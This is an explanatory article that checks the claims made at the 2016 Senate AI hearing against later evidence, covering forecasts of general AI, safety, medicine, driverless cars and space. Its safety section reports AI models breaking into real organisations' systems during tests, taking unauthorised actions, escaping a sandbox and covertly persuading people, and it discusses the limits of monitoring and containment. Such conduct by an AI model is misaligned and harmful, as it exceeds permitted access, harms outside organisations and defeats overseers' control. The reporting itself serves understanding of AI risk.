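# The 2016 Senate hearing "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" and how its claims have aged

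## The hearing: who spoke, what they knew and what record survives

"The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" was a public United States Senate hearing on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and what the federal government should do about it. The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held it on 30 November 2016. Four computer scientists testified: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, said it was the first in Congress on AI.

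The Senate does much of its work in committees, most of which have subcommittees. For a hearing, members invite people who know a subject, or have a stake in it, to submit a prepared statement (the written testimony), speak briefly and take questions. Members use hearings to learn, to get claims on the public record and to show companies and agencies that they are watching, but a hearing does not itself change any law. The parent committee for this hearing was Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), described the hearing only as "a broad overview of the state of artificial intelligence", including its policy implications and effects on commerce. The session began at 2:30 p.m. in room 253 of the Russell Senate Office Building, according to the Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016). Gary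 Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

The hearing was prompted by *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 12 October 2016 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The report made 23 policy recommendations and had a companion plan for federally funded research. The background paragraph in the committee's notice was entirely about the report, and Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* described the hearing as a follow-up to it. Moore and Brockman both drew on it in their testimony. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks before the hearing, so the administration that made the recommendations had less than two months left in office.

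### The witnesses

Horvitz ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond and was interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new non-profit for responsible AI development. He made clear that he was speaking for Microsoft, which was already selling AI tools to software developers and had built live speech translation into Skype. His written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), has the most technical detail. He argued that existing methods could prevent many deaths in hospitals and on the roads, that designers should aim to complement people's abilities, and that research on safety, bias and privacy needed public funding.

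Moore was dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and a former Google vice president. More than 100 faculty and 1,000 students at the university worked on AI or studied it, and federal agencies had long supported that work. Moore (2016) worried about an international "war for talent" in which each graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He suggested "star grants", multi-year awards to keep the top 100 researchers in universities.

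Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked that companies compete on applications but share their basic research (research into general methods rather than products), that government sponsor public contests to measure progress, and that it work with industry on safety, security and ethics. OpenAI stood to gain from the first request because it was a young lab that published its research and had to attract scientists.

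Chien led the artificial intelligence group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that builds robotic spacecraft, and had spent years on software that lets spacecraft plan their own work. According to Engadget, he told the senators that NASA had kept an AI-controlled satellite in orbit for a dozen years and that its Mars rovers relied on AI to navigate. He also said that exploring the solar system offers "no clear financial motive", a remark reported in The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) that amounts to a case for public funding. Chien later served as a congressional appointee on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, from 2018 to 2021 according to JPL's *Official Bio*.

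All four witnesses wanted Washington to spend more on AI research. They may have been right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four employers would benefit. Two did research with federal money, and the other two hired people trained with it. Brockman did cite an outside authority, Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers and had pointed to evidence that the best level of basic research funding was two to four times the actual level.

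The committee's notice listed a fifth witness, Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, but he almost certainly did not testify. Robohub's *Commerce announces first artificial intelligence hearing today, livestream available* (2016) repeated the committee's announcement on the day of the hearing, and Cruz's office wrote afterwards that the senator had "invited five witnesses". But *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, a same-day account by the Computing Research Association, which represents computer science departments and labs, lists four people as appearing. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, also counted four, and Engadget, which went through the speakers in order, called Chien the last. None of these accounts gives a reason for Futreal's absence, though the notice had warned that the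 list could change.

His absence left the panel with nobody who worked in medicine, although speakers at the hearing made large claims about it. The panel had no economist either. After citing economists' forecasts about growth and jobs, Moore said, "I am not an economist by training."

### Artificial intelligence in November 2016

The witnesses described an AI boom that was about four years old. It relied on deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program built from simple connected units. Training gradually adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right outputs for the examples it is given.

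Brockman traced the boom to the ImageNet competition, which Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators at Stanford launched in 2010. Programs had to recognise what was in a picture. The competition served as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, and its designers deliberately made it too hard for the systems that existed then. In 2012 a team of three academics won with a neural network. Companies soon hired all three, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI with Brockman.

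By 2016 the same approach was in commercial use. Horvitz listed speech recognition, face and object recognition, translation between spoken languages and the driver-assistance cameras in Tesla's cars. Google's subsidiary DeepMind had trained networks to play Atari video games. Horvitz and Moore agreed that the main causes were far more digital data and better learning methods, and Horvitz added cheaper storage and greater computing power. In his opening statement, Cruz gave two examples that did not quite fit, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both came before the 2012 result, and Deep Blue used no deep learning and won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves.

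Each of these systems did one kind of task, which is what the witnesses meant by narrow AI. Brockman defined general AI as systems that would have "suites of different capabilities", solve many tasks and "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble". Moore similarly described it as a platform for a wide range of complex tasks in complex environments. Horvitz described a halfway point that he called integrative intelligence, where engineers combine separate skills, such as vision and language to caption a photograph.

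Neither Brockman's definition nor Moore's requires a machine to match a person at everything. A system could improvise its way through many tasks and still fall well short of a competent adult. The same prediction about general AI can therefore be true under Brockman's written definition and false under a stricter one.

The witnesses testified before there were large language models, which are very big neural networks that learn from vast quantities of text by predicting what comes next. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind such models, in 2017. The closest the testimony comes is a passage where Horvitz explains that most machine learning depended on people labelling the examples, and hopes that systems might one day learn without labels, roughly as toddlers do. Learning to predict text needs no such labels, so he had the right research problem, but nothing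 in his list of research directions resembles a machine that writes essays or computer programs on request.

### Was it the first?

Sen. Ted Cruz said at the hearing, "This is the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence." His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully called it the first "focused solely" on the subject. Reporters also qualified the claim. Route Fifty wrote that the hearing "was billed as" the first, and The Register called it the first in the Senate.

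A hearing six months earlier casts doubt on the spoken version. On 25 May 2016 the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both chambers, took evidence on robots and automation. The official print, the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016), records Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, telling members about "artificial intelligence systems, and deep learning" and predicting more pressure on middle-class work. In the same print, Keiper (2016), a second witness, set out three scenarios for the coming decades. The mildest was a change slow enough for workers to absorb, and the most extreme included dangerous "superintelligences" and possibly human extinction. He also asked who would be liable when a self-driving car hurt someone, a question that came up again in November. Peters spoke at the May hearing.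 Cruz belonged to that committee too, but the print does not list him among the senators present.

People at the time saw the May session as at least partly about AI. *U.S. Congress Discusses Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Basic Income* (van Draanen and Clegg, 2016) reported on it in September. The same month, a House subcommittee held a hearing on advanced robotics, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Disrupter Series* (2016).

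Congress had been interested in the wider subject for decades. Keiper noted that a subcommittee of the same joint committee had spent two weeks on automation in October 1955, the year before the Dartmouth workshop that Moore treated as the launch of AI research. In the 1980s, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment covered AI in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, a staff study rather than a hearing.

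None of these had AI as its whole subject, so they don't contradict the press release. Cruz's spoken statement is true only if "on artificial intelligence" means "only on artificial intelligence". Neither he nor his office offered evidence for the stronger reading, and it would take a lot of evidence to rule out every hearing since the 1950s. The CRA writer probably struck the right tone by reporting that Cruz "thought" it was the first.

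### What survives, and how to judge it

The written testimony is the most reliable part of the record because it preserves the witnesses' exact words, but it is also the most rehearsed. The livelier material came out during the questions, which are recorded in the committee's video, press coverage and the official transcript, which the Government Publishing Office printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017).

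The press reports are decent but not exact. Brockman wrote in his statement that the United States has "a lead, but hardly a monopoly" in AI, while The Register quotes him as saying "We have a lead but we don't have the monopoly." He may have paraphrased his statement when he spoke, or The Register may have quoted him slightly loosely as he read it aloud, but the meaning is the same.

The surviving accounts are less reliable on numbers. Moore told the senators that the country should train a million young people in AI, a figure that isn't in his written testimony. CRA quotes him as saying "a million of the nation's high schoolers". Engadget reports a million "middle school kids", of whom perhaps 1% would stay in the field, and then mentions ending up with 400 experts, although 1% of a million is 10,000. Route Fifty doesn't mention the million and says Moore recommended teaching science and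 mathematics from elementary school. CRA also reports that when John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how to win the competition for talent, Moore answered that it began in middle school. So he may have named high schoolers as the people to train and middle school as the place to start, and a reporter may have merged the two.

Oral remarks are therefore safest to cite when two reporters agree on them. Both CRA and The Register reported Moore's description of current AI systems as "idiot savants", and three outlets mention Cruz's question about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The record of Brockman's estimate of when general AI might arrive is weaker. The Register reported it, but it is not in his written statement.

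Anyone checking that afternoon's claims ten years later has to ask separately whether each one came true, whether it can be judged yet, and whether it was reasonable given what was known in 2016. Some can't be judged yet. Cruz and Brockman, for example, both cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035, which is still more than eight years away as of December 2026.

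The third question is meant to separate a forecaster's care from luck. The fair standard, which has to be fixed, is what a well-informed witness could have read by 30 November 2016. That included the White House report, Keiper's testimony from May and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research paper from that summer on how AI systems might cause accidents. Horvitz and Brockman both cited the paper to the subcommittee. A witness who passed over a danger discussed in these sources can't claim that nobody had thought of it.

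Much of the testimony was advice rather than prediction, so we can judge it by whether Congress took it and whether the witnesses' reasons for it held up.

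## Forecasts of general AI and warnings about safety, checked against tests and incidents

Cruz raised the dangers of AI with a joke, according to Route Fifty: "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Elon Musk was right to compare building AI to "summoning the demon". Musk was one of the two chairmen of OpenAI, Brockman's organization.

The witnesses played down the prospect of general AI. Horvitz complained of hyperbole, especially from Hollywood, and said, in a reporter's paraphrase, that Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with current technology. The Register quoted Moore as saying that the AI systems he called "idiot savants" were "only able to search the space we prescribe really well". Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer.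 But CRA reported that all the witnesses agreed people should start thinking about the dangers now. Horvitz thought it useful to imagine bad outcomes in order to prevent them.

As a description of 2016, this was right. None of these accounts reports a witness promising that nothing would go wrong later. Horvitz had come closer to saying that in early 2015. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His reason was that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. Moore was bolder in his written testimony than at the hearing, crediting deep learning with the potential to take the field from narrow AI to general AI.

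### Ten to a hundred years

Brockman gave the only estimate in years that the press accounts record. Counted from the hearing, his range runs from November 2026 to November 2116. The forecast would be wrong if general AI arrived before the end of November 2026 or still had not arrived in 2116. Hardly anyone who attended the hearing will be alive in 2116, so in practice they could only see the forecast proved wrong if general AI arrived earlier than he predicted.

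A range without probabilities also omits most of what a senator would want to know. If every year in it is equally likely, the halfway point is 2071. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely (10 to 20 years, 20 to 40, and so on), it is around 2048. Both dates fit what Brockman said, but they would justify quite different policies.

Whether the forecast range has already failed depends on the definition of general AI. His written testimony defined it as systems that solve many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble. AI agents arguably did that before the range began, so by that definition the forecast was probably a little too slow. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from earlier in 2026, Kantrowitz repeated an OpenAI employee's story about Codex, the company's coding agent. When a user asked it to help edit a video, Codex built a plugin for the editing program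 and began dividing the footage into chapters. That is one anecdote from the company that sells the product, but coding agents also improvise on a smaller scale when they hit an error and try something else.

OpenAI's later definition is much stricter. Brockman testified again on 26 June 2018, at a hearing held partly to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence, according to its charter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its examples of such work included starting companies, making business deals and writing books. By this definition, general AI had not clearly arrived by December 2026, and the forecast range could still prove correct.

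The best-known attempt to measure AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run AI agents on the same tasks and fit a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models' horizons at up to 27 hours.

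That is a little under five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. The earlier pace was one doubling every seven months, according to the introduction to *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. At that pace, the horizon would be only about seven hours by now. The comparison is rough because the newer figure comes from new and harder tasks.

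A model with a 27-hour horizon will fail about half the time at tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can stand in for an employee for 27 hours. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole and not just on what a program can check. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability, which many employers would care about, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all very short.

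The bigger problem for applying the 2018 definition is that the clearest acceleration has come where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, which are also natural targets for training because answers can be checked automatically. Models did badly on the tasks in METR's update that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Making a business deal resembles these judgement tasks more than it resembles fixing a bug.

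Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a sound scale, one on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, nobody can extend the task-length curve to predict when general AI will arrive, even though hours are a good unit for the length of a task.

Brockman thinks AI has reached the threshold or is very close. In spring 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there". *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) set this remark against a cognitive scientist's view that the field is nowhere close. Later that year, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said "we're into the AGI era now". He guessed that OpenAI's previous model, its new model Astra or the one after would cross most people's threshold. He also admitted that OpenAI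 had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, which hadn't happened. As president of an AI company, Brockman has obvious reasons to talk this way, and The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reported that Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis doubt that language models alone will be enough. If Brockman is right, though, the early end of the range given in 2016 was nearly exact, even though the range sounded evasive.

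The witnesses missed the route to more general AI. Horvitz listed computing power among the causes of the AI boom and asked for better data-centre hardware, but none of the written statements suggested that vastly more computing, applied to much the same kind of network, might produce general ability. Brockman made that case to the House 19 months later. OpenAI had found that the computing power behind the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. It had grown 300,000-fold, whereas the historical pace of computer hardware would have produced 12-fold growth. He also mentioned a new OpenAI language model that had learned from unlabelled books. Horvitz had hoped that AI would "one day" learn without labels, and in under two years working systems were beginning to do so. The company trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing.

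### The risks on Horvitz's list

Horvitz's written testimony has the fullest account of what might go wrong. He worried about "costly, unintended actions" by systems in high-stakes jobs, and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on how these could happen. Brockman, whose OpenAI colleagues had helped write the paper, called it a roadmap for safety research. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, which had to explain a set of unintended actions by its own AI systems ten years after the hearing.

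Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own operational security as well as two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

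Horvitz had warned in a footnote that systems developed in the closed world of a laboratory could encounter unexpected situations in the open world. In these incidents, models that were already in the open world acted as if they were still in the laboratory. The configuration mistake can't fully explain this kind of behaviour, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

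TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but the rate doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for these tests and most users never ask a model to break into anything. The first search also missed a batch of transcripts, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model can spot misconduct by another. The incidents also can't show what a company that searched less hard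 would have found.

Horvitz was mostly wrong about the direction of cyberattacks, because he wrote about people attacking AI systems, for instance by slipping false examples into their training data. Moore did say at the hearing that AI was "available to the bad guys too", though his written testimony was mainly about AI as a defence. Neither described an AI system breaking into a computer without anyone intending it. An OpenAI model did that in 2026, when it escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that the sandbox had been real and that the model had done "very creative things" to escape. His interviewer was unconvinced and asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the sandbox properly. The question was fair, since Brockman had told the Senate that security should come first. OpenAI has since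 moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

Horvitz also mentioned fears that smart systems might modify "their own operating parameters and machinery". The nearest large-scale development is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which is less direct because people still decide what to build. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. According to Route Fifty, Horvitz said the problem of systems that update themselves was one to answer "today", meaning in 2016, which looks like good advice.

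His warning about manipulation was more precise, describing systems that could influence people's beliefs in ways they couldn't detect. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers tried almost exactly this by secretly posting AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Nobody there seems to have noticed until the researchers disclosed the experiment. A draft of their results reported that the comments persuaded people several times as often as human ones did. The researchers argued that telling users beforehand would have ruined the experiment, but after an outcry they decided not to publish the results. Because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, the experiment provides only limited evidence about elections.

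Horvitz's remedies have a mixed record. He proposed verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, along with real-time monitoring and the failsafe designs that engineers use in other fields. Moore wrote that traditional verification was "not fully applicable" to systems that learn, and he was right, because no developer can prove that a large language model will stay within those limits. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, conceded that much of how such models work "remains a mystery", unlike the probability-based systems he had spent decades building.

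Developers still use verification, but mainly to check what a model produces. When OpenAI used its own model to optimise a chip design, the engineers let it continue with a month to go without reading all its changes, because they had set up the design process so that they could verify the design was correct. For a model's behaviour, developers rely on monitoring and containment, and Anthropic's incidents show the weakness of containment. Horvitz had said that any guarantee of safe operation depended on whether the "assumptions and learnings about the world hold", and in those incidents an assumption about an internet connection did not hold.

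### Openness and secrecy

Brockman told the Senate that "the industry labs are publishing everything they discover", which was an overstatement even in 2016. He himself said that companies kept the details of their products private, and The Register pointed out that Apple had published no papers and that none explained how IBM's Watson worked. But the claim fairly described basic research at Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and Brockman called losing that openness "the biggest risk".

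OpenAI then gave up much of its openness. Its 2023 report on the language model GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. Asked about Astra's architecture in 2026, Brockman said, "we're not talking about the internal details". According to an episode summary by Farnam Street, OpenAI also stopped showing its models' reasoning traces, the working they write out before an answer, and "had to abandon its pure nonprofit structure". In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a non-profit foundation.

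Brockman had argued that openness kept the world's AI researchers gathered around the United States. Chinese companies have since done a good deal of the sharing. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model as open weights, which anyone could download and run, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. (Open weights are only partly open, since companies usually keep the training data private.) OpenAI, the leading American lab that had promised open research, no longer led it. It released open-weight models in August 2025, but not its strongest ones.

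A serious argument for secrecy is that a method that speeds up one lab will speed up any lab that reads about it, including a careless one. OpenAI's 2018 charter already said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Brockman now talks about a "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders can use a new model's hacking skills to fix their systems before attackers have anything as good. Publishing the methods behind the model would shorten that period. He also says that a few labs shouldn't keep such capabilities to themselves forever, so his position has changed less than his company's practice.

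But secrecy also protects profits, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In 2016 The Register argued for openness, using the example of a Chinese paper that claimed software could identify criminals from their faces. Other researchers could scrutinise the paper because it was public.

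### Measuring progress

Brockman's advice on measurement has held up better. He told the senators that static datasets (fixed collections of examples with known answers) were a poor way to measure systems that act in the world, and he asked for contests in areas such as robotics and personal assistants. METR's tests are roughly what he wanted, because an agent has to take a series of actions and deal with the results. They also reveal weaknesses that an exam would not. In March 2025 METR noted that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, although models already did well on many exams.

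He also wanted the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has tested companies' models under voluntary agreements. But much of the public tracking has come from outside government, and two of the witnesses helped to start it. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, grew out of a Stanford study that Horvitz founded, and Brockman told the House in 2018 that OpenAI was helping to develop it. METR, whose figures now dominate arguments about the pace of AI, is a private non-profit. Anthropic agreed to give METR inside access but kept the right to redact what it wrote.

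## Promised benefits and job losses, checked against field results and statistics

The benefits promised at the hearing are easier to check than the forecasts of general AI because most of them included a number. The evidence is strongest for cars and weakest for the economy as a whole.

### Hospital errors

Horvitz called AI "a sleeping giant for healthcare". He said software for catching hospital mistakes could save "tens of thousands of patients per year" in the United States, where he said preventable errors were killing "nearly 1,000 citizens per day".

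The daily figure is near the top of a very wide range. Horvitz cited three estimates of yearly deaths from medical error: nearly 100,000, more than 250,000 and more than 400,000. Researchers got the two larger ones by multiplying death rates from a few small studies by the number of US hospital admissions. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the largest estimate implies that error causes more than half of those deaths, which is hard to believe.

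*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies in which doctors reviewed the records of patients who had died. The reviewers judged about 3% of the deaths preventable, or roughly 22,000 a year nationally. If that is right, software would have to prevent nearly all of them to save tens of thousands of patients. But reviewers often disagree about which deaths were preventable, and a chart may not record the mistake. Horvitz quoted published figures accurately but didn't mention that researchers had been arguing about such estimates since at least 2001.

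The best evidence for his claim comes from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. Its software uses patients' records to predict who is likely to deteriorate, and specially trained nurses review the alerts remotely before contacting the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined 19 hospitals that introduced the system at different times. The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which staff received an alert with 28,462 in which the software would have raised one but wasn't yet in use. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the alerts.

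Kaiser estimated the saving at about 500 lives a year. A crude extrapolation from Kaiser's 4.4 million members in the region to the whole country gives more than 30,000, so Horvitz's number was not absurd. But the study wasn't randomised, the nurses may have produced much of the benefit, and few hospitals are as well organised. A sepsis alert sold to hundreds of American hospitals did much worse when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

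Few randomised trials have tested whether medical AI reduces deaths. In a Taiwanese trial with 15,965 patients, Lin and colleagues (2024) used AI to read electrocardiograms and warn doctors about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Newer trials mostly measure errors or missed disease. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Kenyan clinics, where a language model checked clinicians' decisions as they worked. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients did not report clearly better outcomes. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

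Software can catch errors, as Horvitz predicted, and it has probably saved lives in some hospitals. Nobody has shown that it saves tens of thousands of lives a year across the country. Engadget's 2016 example of what AI could already do, IBM's Watson identifying a rare leukaemia, has aged worse. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson's health data business.

### Automatic braking and driverless cars

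Horvitz also cited a 2012 study in which Kristofer Kusano and Hampton Gabler estimated that warnings, assisted braking and automatic braking could cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by nearly 50%. They simulated how real crashes would have gone if the cars had carried these systems.

Results from real cars have come close to those from the simulation. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which combines carmakers' data with police crash reports, published a study in January 2025 covering 98 million vehicles and 21 million crashes. Automatic braking cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. In an earlier round of the project, the reduction for crashes with serious injuries was about 42%. People who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully, but the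 numbers are large and consistent, and the claim has held up very well.

Automatic braking has done much less to reduce the total number of deaths. Gary Peters told the hearing that about 35,000 people a year died on American roads, as Engadget reported, which was right for 2015. The toll passed 43,000 in 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 39,345 deaths for 2024 and a fall of about 8% in the first half of 2025. Rear-end collisions cause many injuries but relatively few deaths. When NHTSA decided in 2024 to require automatic braking in new cars, it expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, about 1% of the total.

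Peters also said that human error caused 94% of the deaths. The number comes from an NHTSA survey of fatal and non-fatal crashes, in which investigators recorded the last failure in the chain of events that led to each crash. NHTSA warned against reading this as blame. A crash counts as human error if a driver misjudges a badly designed junction, even though a better junction might also have prevented it. Replacing drivers with computers therefore wouldn't prevent 94% of deaths, even if the computers never made mistakes.

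Kusano now works for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes in the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for people driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data.

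The study covers too few miles to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ordinary drivers would probably have had one death or none over the distance Waymo covered. Americans together drive that far in about nine minutes. Horvitz's hope of saving "many thousands of lives" a year on the road remains plausible, but there are still far too few driverless taxis to do it.

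### Satellites and Mars rovers

Chien was mostly describing things that already worked. The AI software on the satellite, Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), was supposed to run for six months. It ran for more than 12 years, according to NASA JPL's *How A.I. Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* (2017), until the mission ended four months after the hearing.

The software analysed pictures on board for heat, floods or ice. When it found something, it could alert scientists and schedule more pictures for a later orbit. This took a few hours, compared with weeks when people on the ground did it. The software also accepted requests from other satellites. In January 2017, volcanologists asked for pictures of an eruption in Ethiopia and learned that EO-1 had already taken them.

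"AI-controlled" was a fair description. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* credits the software with more than 67,000 images and about 3 million commands, and says it controlled everything except changes to the satellite's orbit. The AI was modest by today's standards. It combined planning software with an older kind of machine learning that sorted pixels into snow, water, ice, land and cloud, and engineers set limits on what it could do.

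EO-1 had to photograph a target before its software could identify it as interesting. Chien's team has since worked on a satellite that selects its targets in advance. The method is called Dynamic Targeting, and NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes its first flight test, in July 2025. A briefcase-sized satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. Its software found the clouds, chose a clear target and pointed the camera at it as the satellite passed overhead. The whole process took 60 to 90 seconds, without intervention from the ground.

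Clouds block the view of such satellites up to two-thirds of the time, so avoiding them could save a lot of storage and transmission. But avoiding clouds is the easy version of the task. Chien's team left looking for fires, eruptions and storms until after the first test, and JPL did not say in its announcement how many useless pictures the satellite avoided.

The rovers have also advanced. In July 2016, JPL announced that its Curiosity rover could choose some of its own targets for a laser that analyses rocks. Its successor, Perseverance, has driven itself for more than 90% of its journey, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). Its navigation software checks for obstacles up to 15 metres ahead and steers around them. People on Earth still plan each day and mark areas that the rover must avoid.

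In December 2025, engineers gave part of that planning to a generative model. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and plotted a route as a series of waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

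A general-purpose model had therefore done a job that specialists had done for 28 years, though it did not do it alone. Perseverance had driven farther, 412 metres, that June, and the two AI-planned drives make up about 1% of the distance the rover has covered on Mars. JPL published no comparison with the routes its human planners would have chosen over the same ground, so we don't know whether Claude's routes were better or only quicker to produce.

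Chien thinks progress has been slow. Chien (2025) wrote in *AI for Science (Space)* that AI had been in use in space for decades at "a small proportion of its potential impact". In April 2025 he complained that the aerospace sector "has not been as fast as it needs to be", according to a press list kept by NASA JPL's AI group. In the talk *AI for Science*, Mercer (2026), chief technologist of NASA's science directorate, listed only four demonstrations of autonomy in space during 2025, although the technology began running a satellite in 2004.

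His remark that exploration has "no clear financial motive" helps to explain this. Commercial interest in space has grown considerably, and Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) puts AI at the centre of the sector. Private companies built the Dynamic Targeting satellite and its AI processor, and another company trained the model that planned the rover's route. But nobody has found a way to make money from studying Martian rocks. The companies developed their products for customers on Earth, and NASA still pays to adapt them for science.

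### Jobs and growth

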